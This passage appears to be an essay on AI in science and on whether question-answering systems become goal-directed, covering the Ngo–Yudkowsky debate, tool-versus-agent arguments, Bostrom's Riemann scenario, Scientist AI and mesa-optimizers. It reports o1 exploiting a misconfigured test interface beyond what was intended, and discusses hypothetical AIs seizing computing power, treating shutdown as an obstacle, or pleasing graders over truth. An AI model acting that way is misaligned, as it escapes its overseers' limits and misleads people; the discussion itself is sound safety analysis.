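Predictors can also replace experiments on a large scale. Biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions for many proteins whose structures nobody has measured, and GNoME's network removed the need for most simulations that would have failed. This approach depends on new cases resembling old ones. A new drug's safety, by contrast, depends on reactions throughout the body that no archive records.

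The literature is also an incomplete record of past experiments. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. Suppose twenty laboratories test a drug that doesn't work, one gets a positive result by chance, and only that one publishes. A system that reads every paper will find one success and no failures. The answer may be in the other nineteen laboratories' notebooks, but reading $D$ more carefully won't reveal it because those results were never published.

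AI systems could make this gap worse. Evans reports that none of the tested models proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without prompting, although people propose them more freely. An analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 found that published null claims fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the fall.

### A growing queue

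If proposing ideas becomes easy while testing them stays slow, untested ideas should accumulate. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK and found some evidence of this. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. And 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

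The survey relied on scientists' own impressions. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it also recruited them through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI. A later bottleneck is also not always in the laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that physical experiments or data collection constrained nearly a quarter of the respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

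A queue can also grow because AI produces many poor ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that most are plausible enough to belong in the queue. Checking AI output takes time even before an experiment begins. Among the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying it.

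Automated laboratories could shorten the wait for experiments in some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Some delays would remain even with faster robots, because cells need time to grow. A trial of whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome, and they need long trials to show that it does.

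## Does a need for search make a question-answering system goal-directed?

An AI company could try to make powerful AI safer by building a system that only answers questions and leaves all actions to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system an oracle. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case for "tool" AI in 2011, and the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes it at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the driver the best one, and has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

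Google Maps answers a familiar kind of question, though. Several writers have argued that a system for answering new and difficult questions would be more dangerous. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. A new kind of question has no solved cases, so the system has to search for an answer.
2. A strong search finds whatever scores well, including means that nobody intended.
3. Some hard questions ask how to bring something about, and the answers that score well are plans that allow for how people and events will respond.
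4. A system that only answers questions would therefore plan inside its answers, and following those plans could be dangerous.

The second step needs no assumption about goals. When correct candidates are rare enough, most candidates that pass an imperfect evaluator are wrong. So the harder the question, the more likely a search is to return an answer that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, as AlphaEvolve's searches sometimes did.

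### When the answer is a plan

The third and fourth steps were the subject of a debate on the chat service Discord in September 2021 between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, replied that the danger lies in strong search itself, however a system carries it out. He described such a search as looking for inputs that go into a result function and then a scoring function. In symbols, it looks for

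$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A} S(R(a)),$$

where $A$ is the set of candidates, $R(a)$ is the result of candidate $a$, and $S$ is the score of that result.

For a proof in Lean, $R(a)$ is only whether Lean accepts a piece of text, but for a plan to double a country's harvest, it is a prediction of what would happen if people followed the plan, including the effects on farmers, rivers and anyone who objected. In a search for the largest harvest, these effects matter only as means to that harvest, unless the score counts them.

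Ngo suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations and never tries to achieve anything in the real one. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could give it the real situation as its next hypothetical, and it would then produce dangerous plans without any internal change. Nate Soares, who was moderating, noted that describing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted this, but he didn't think that putting a person in between would add much safety. If a system designs molecular machines, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

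A person between the system's plan and its execution helps if that person can understand the plan and reject it. Yudkowsky assumes in his example that nobody can, which is plausible for a plan that is hard both to find and to check. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to them.

### The exception for mathematics

Yudkowsky conceded that if the world needed only a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, a fairly shallow system might produce it by combining a huge number of memorized patterns with a deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought a superhuman theorem prover without agency was much easier to build than a safe system for most other tasks.

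Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed why science is harder to make safe than mathematics. People have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a machine can check a proof. A scientific system has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it needs a model of that world. If it also designs experiments, it has to search for arrangements of objects and people that will have particular effects. Yudkowsky put one kind of system between mathematics and active science, a system that only analyses existing data, such as the records of a particle collider it neither built nor ran.

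AlphaProof is quite close to the shallow prover that Yudkowsky described, but its tree search solved none of the nine Erdős problems that a general-purpose language model later solved with a simple loop and Lean. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* gives a related reason for optimism, starting from the observation that AI solved several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. AlphaFold fits this pattern, but general-purpose models produced the largest proofs of 2026, so the safest kind of theorem prover has so far not been the most capable.

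In 2021, Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that dangerous AI would look like GPT-3, then the leading language model. He expected dangerous systems to have an adjustable search depth, which GPT-3 lacked. Developers can now make a similar adjustment to reasoning models by letting them think for longer.

### Why tools might become agents

Gwern argues that a system confined to answering questions would also be worse at answering them, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which tools to use. Suppose a material melts at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether it has melted at one temperature. A system that picks each temperature itself can halve the range with each test and find the melting point to within a degree in ten tests. With temperatures chosen at random, it would need on the order of a thousand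 tests.

He adds what he calls a trivial proof that, with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. This is true, but it doesn't show how much better the agent would be, or that its extra abilities must be dangerous. Many of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely. The program that halves the temperature range chooses its own experiments, but it is a few lines long and could not plan anything else.

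Gwern argues on economic grounds that companies that remove people from a system will overtake the others, because people slow it down. If a person's checks take up half of a process's time, making everything else instant only doubles the speed. The pressure to remove people is strong in financial trading, where fractions of a second matter, but it should be much weaker in slow experimental work. If a drug trial takes ten years and a committee spends a week reviewing the plan, removing the committee saves about 0.2% of the time.

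*Tools want to become agents* makes the narrower argument that a tool asked for the most effective plan using the available resources may propose that it be allowed to act as an agent. The tool is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the best one. This argument applies to requests for plans, but not to a request for a proof.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He is describing behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or internal mechanisms. He thinks any system able to finish long projects must keep returning to some target, because such projects keep running into surprises. He also thinks the target will probably differ from the one the developers intended, and that an attempt to shut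 the system down would be one more obstacle.

By this definition, a model that works on a proof for days and recovers from dozens of failed ideas wants a proof. But the definition doesn't specify which obstacles the system can overcome. AlphaProof can recover from a failed tactic, but it stops if someone turns off its computers, because no Lean tactic prevents that. A review posted below the essay lists three ways to avoid the bad outcome: giving the AI a strong enough wish to act with integrity, designing its wants so that they don't extend to betraying people, or keeping people in the loop, for example with oracles.

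### Candidates, scores and resources

How far the argument applies to a particular system depends partly on what the system searches over, what scores the candidates, and who decides how it spends time, tools and computing power. These can differ a great deal between systems that all search extensively.

| System | What it searches over | What scores the candidates | Who controls the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
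| FunSearch | Short functions | A fixed program | The developers and a fixed program |
| AlphaProof | Steps of a Lean proof | Lean, with a trained network guiding the search | The developers and fixed rules |
| A team of agents with shell access | Ideas, messages and commands to a computer | Other agents, tests and sometimes Lean | Partly the agents |
| Bostrom's imagined AI | Any physical action | Its own certainty about the answer | The AI |

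FunSearch tries a million programs, but every candidate is a function that ranks points or items. The only unintended way for it to score well is to exploit a fault in the scoring program, which produces a wrong answer. This depends on running the programs in isolation. If they could open files or network connections, a search over programs would also be a search over actions.

AlphaProof can use hundreds of days of computing on one problem. More computing lets it explore more proofs, but none of them contains a plan for doing anything outside Lean. So a search can become much stronger without becoming broader. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on tools, makes the same point about constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of conditions. People run powerful ones every day without expecting an agent to emerge. This is a good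 reply to the claim that strong search is dangerous in itself, but it is less reassuring about searches through plans.

An agent with shell access can run typed commands on a computer, so it changes something real each time it tests an idea. Strictly evaluating its answers is then not enough. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to obtain secret text from another machine, which had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured interface that controlled the test machines and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the text. The text was correct, so the evaluator worked as it should, but nobody had intended the model to get it that way.

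An evaluator can also depend on people. Co-Scientist's tournaments reward hypotheses that win debates, and developers often train language models on human ratings. Even if a system has no shell or laboratory and can only print text, a misleading answer may then score better than an honest one, because the score depends on how the text affects a reader.

Control over resources matters most when a question is very hard. In the simple model of search, a thousand times as many tries can turn a 0.1% chance of success into a 63% chance. If the system gets credit only for success and can obtain more computers, doing so will be one of its best moves. Bostrom, in a passage that Gwern quotes, describes software that plans its own search and decides to start by acquiring computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. More tries improve AlphaProof's chances in the same way, but only the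 people running it can give it more computing power.

The agent teams fall between AlphaProof and Bostrom's software because they controlled some of their resources within limits that people had set. The Navier–Stokes agents could run code and divide up the work, but OpenAI controlled their number and their access to the internet. Claude assigned the work on the zeta zeros, while an employee decided whether to continue. Such limits may not be secure, since the o1 case shows that a test environment can contain openings its builders don't know about.

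### Bostrom's solar system

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It converts the solar system, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computers for the calculation. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had suggested a similar example earlier.

The danger in this story comes more from a goal with no limit on what the AI may do or use than from the difficulty of the theorem. Even a finished proof might not stop the AI. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the book that an AI can never be completely certain it has reached its goal. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that every proof checker shared the same bug, building another checker would make the answer slightly more certain, and an AI with no other goal would have no reason not to build it. After the real proof appeared, people ran a second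 checker and were satisfied, because they had other uses for their time and computers.

The proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 took about six weeks, with a mathematician choosing the approach, and did not require a solar system's worth of computing. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. So an AI system can contribute most of a proof of this difficulty while a person decides what it works on.

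The proof does not test Bostrom's argument, however. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone gave Claude the hypothesis as its only goal, along with unlimited freedom to act, or that Claude could have taken over the solar system if it had tried. People who accept Bostrom's argument and people who reject it would both have expected this project to end without a catastrophe, so the outcome is little evidence for either view.

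Yudkowsky nevertheless saw the proof as a serious warning. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90%. In the longer version that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the company's output is not immediately deadly, but the process behind it may soon lead to something that is. He expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

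This is consistent with his 2021 concession, which was about a shallow system that could do little besides prove theorems, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. He is concerned about what else the same methods can produce, and a Lean certificate provides no evidence about that.

Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. The need for definite tests gives this view some support, since experiments in biology are often slow and only partly informative. That need is less reassuring about AI research, where many tests are quick. For example, measuring a program's speed on a graphics processor takes moments, and TTT-Discover has already beaten human experts at improving it. Forecasts are a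 poor guide to what AI will remain unable to do. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

### Services and a scientist without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler responded to the older picture of a single all-purpose agent by arguing that people could get superhuman abilities in every field from a large collection of AI services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. A service that designs engines might search through billions of designs, but it would still deliver one and stop. Other services would test the design, and people would decide whether to build it. In Drexler's view, agents would be one product among many, and nobody would need one to get the benefits of advanced AI.

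OpenAI's protein work, which divided the job between a general model, specialized models and a laboratory, resembled this arrangement. Its weak point is where the services connect. If a company links a service that proposes experiments to one that orders materials and another that runs robots, and adds a manager that keeps going until it gets a result, the whole system searches over actions even though none of its parts does. Limits therefore have to apply to the combined system. Gwern, who concludes the opposite, lists Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically. Developers used general agents for the largest proofs of 2026, which supports Gwern on this point.

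Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more specific design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). Their Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Neither has goals in the world. The system weighs each theory $T$ by how probable the data $D$ make it, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

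$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T).$$

Suppose one theory, with a probability of 40%, implies that a drug is safe, and two others, with probabilities of 35% and 25%, imply that it is harmful. A search that keeps only the most probable theory would lead to the answer "safe", while the Scientist AI would report a 60% chance of harm.

This design generates and tests many hypotheses, on the premise that new science needs search. It is meant to answer the argument from search by searching over explanations and scoring them on how well they fit the data and how simple they are. The score doesn't depend on what happens after somebody reads the answer, so a system of this kind would have no reason to prefer theories that persuade people or give it more computers.

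The Scientist AI is hard to build, though. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible theory, so a trained network has to approximate it, and good scores on known data don't guarantee that the network computes what its designers intended. The design also doesn't solve the problem of dangerous requests. Someone could ask which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed and follow the answer. Like Ngo's hypothetical planner, the Scientist AI would then have supplied most of what an agent needs.

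The other difficulty is that when existing data don't settle a question, the Scientist AI can report its uncertainty, but someone has to run experiments to collect more data. The AI could rank possible experiments by how much information they are likely to provide. This is a search over actions, and information alone is a bad criterion because it ignores harm. For example, deliberately infecting volunteers with a deadly virus would often be a faster way to learn whether a vaccine works than waiting for natural infections. People can reject such an experiment if they review the proposal first, and the review adds little delay when the experiment takes months.

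### Would intuition alone be safer?

A system can pursue an outcome effectively with hardly any search, so answering in a single step does not necessarily make it safer. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained looks at most one move ahead, yet it steers games towards checkmate against nearly any human opponent. In Soares's sense of "want", it wants checkmate about as much as a conventional chess engine does. By contrast, the program that checks all 32 subsets of five numbers searches exhaustively without steering towards any outcome.

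Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat pouncing on a mouse. Much of the cat's brain may be looking up patterns, without searching at that moment. Yet the patterns all help to catch the mouse, because evolution and then the cat's own failures and successes adjusted them. Similarly, the answers of a purely intuitive oracle could all push towards some outcome if its training had rewarded that outcome.

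The search may also happen inside the network. Training is a search through possible settings of a network's weights, and it may find a network that runs a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses this case and calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective is whatever happened to score well in training, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

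Suppose developers reward an oracle for answers that human graders mark as correct, and the graders are right 99% of the time. A network that searches for answers the graders will accept would score slightly higher than one that searches for true answers, which loses credit whenever the graders are wrong. Training would therefore favour the first network, other things being equal. On open questions, where graders can't tell what is true, the two networks could give completely different answers. The Sokoban network is good evidence that training can produce an internal search without anyone programming one, although that network searched for ways to push boxes onto targets. Nobody has shown that answering without visible reasoning means a language model has a hidden objective such as winning graders' approval.

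A single forward pass also limits how long a plan the network can compute. The network can still use plans that training has stored in its weights, much as the chess network uses what it learned from Stockfish. A system that answers in one step gives people little to inspect, whereas an explicit search lets them read the rejected candidates, replace a faulty evaluator or stop the search halfway.

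Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building a search into a system by hand might even reduce the danger of a hidden search inside the network. If a program like AlphaProof's tree search already compares the options, training is less likely to produce a network that does the same thing internally. That benefit shrinks as the network does more of the reasoning. AlphaProof's network proposes one proof step at a time, while an agent like Gemini or Claude may reason for an hour before it submits a candidate, and the outer program receives only that candidate.
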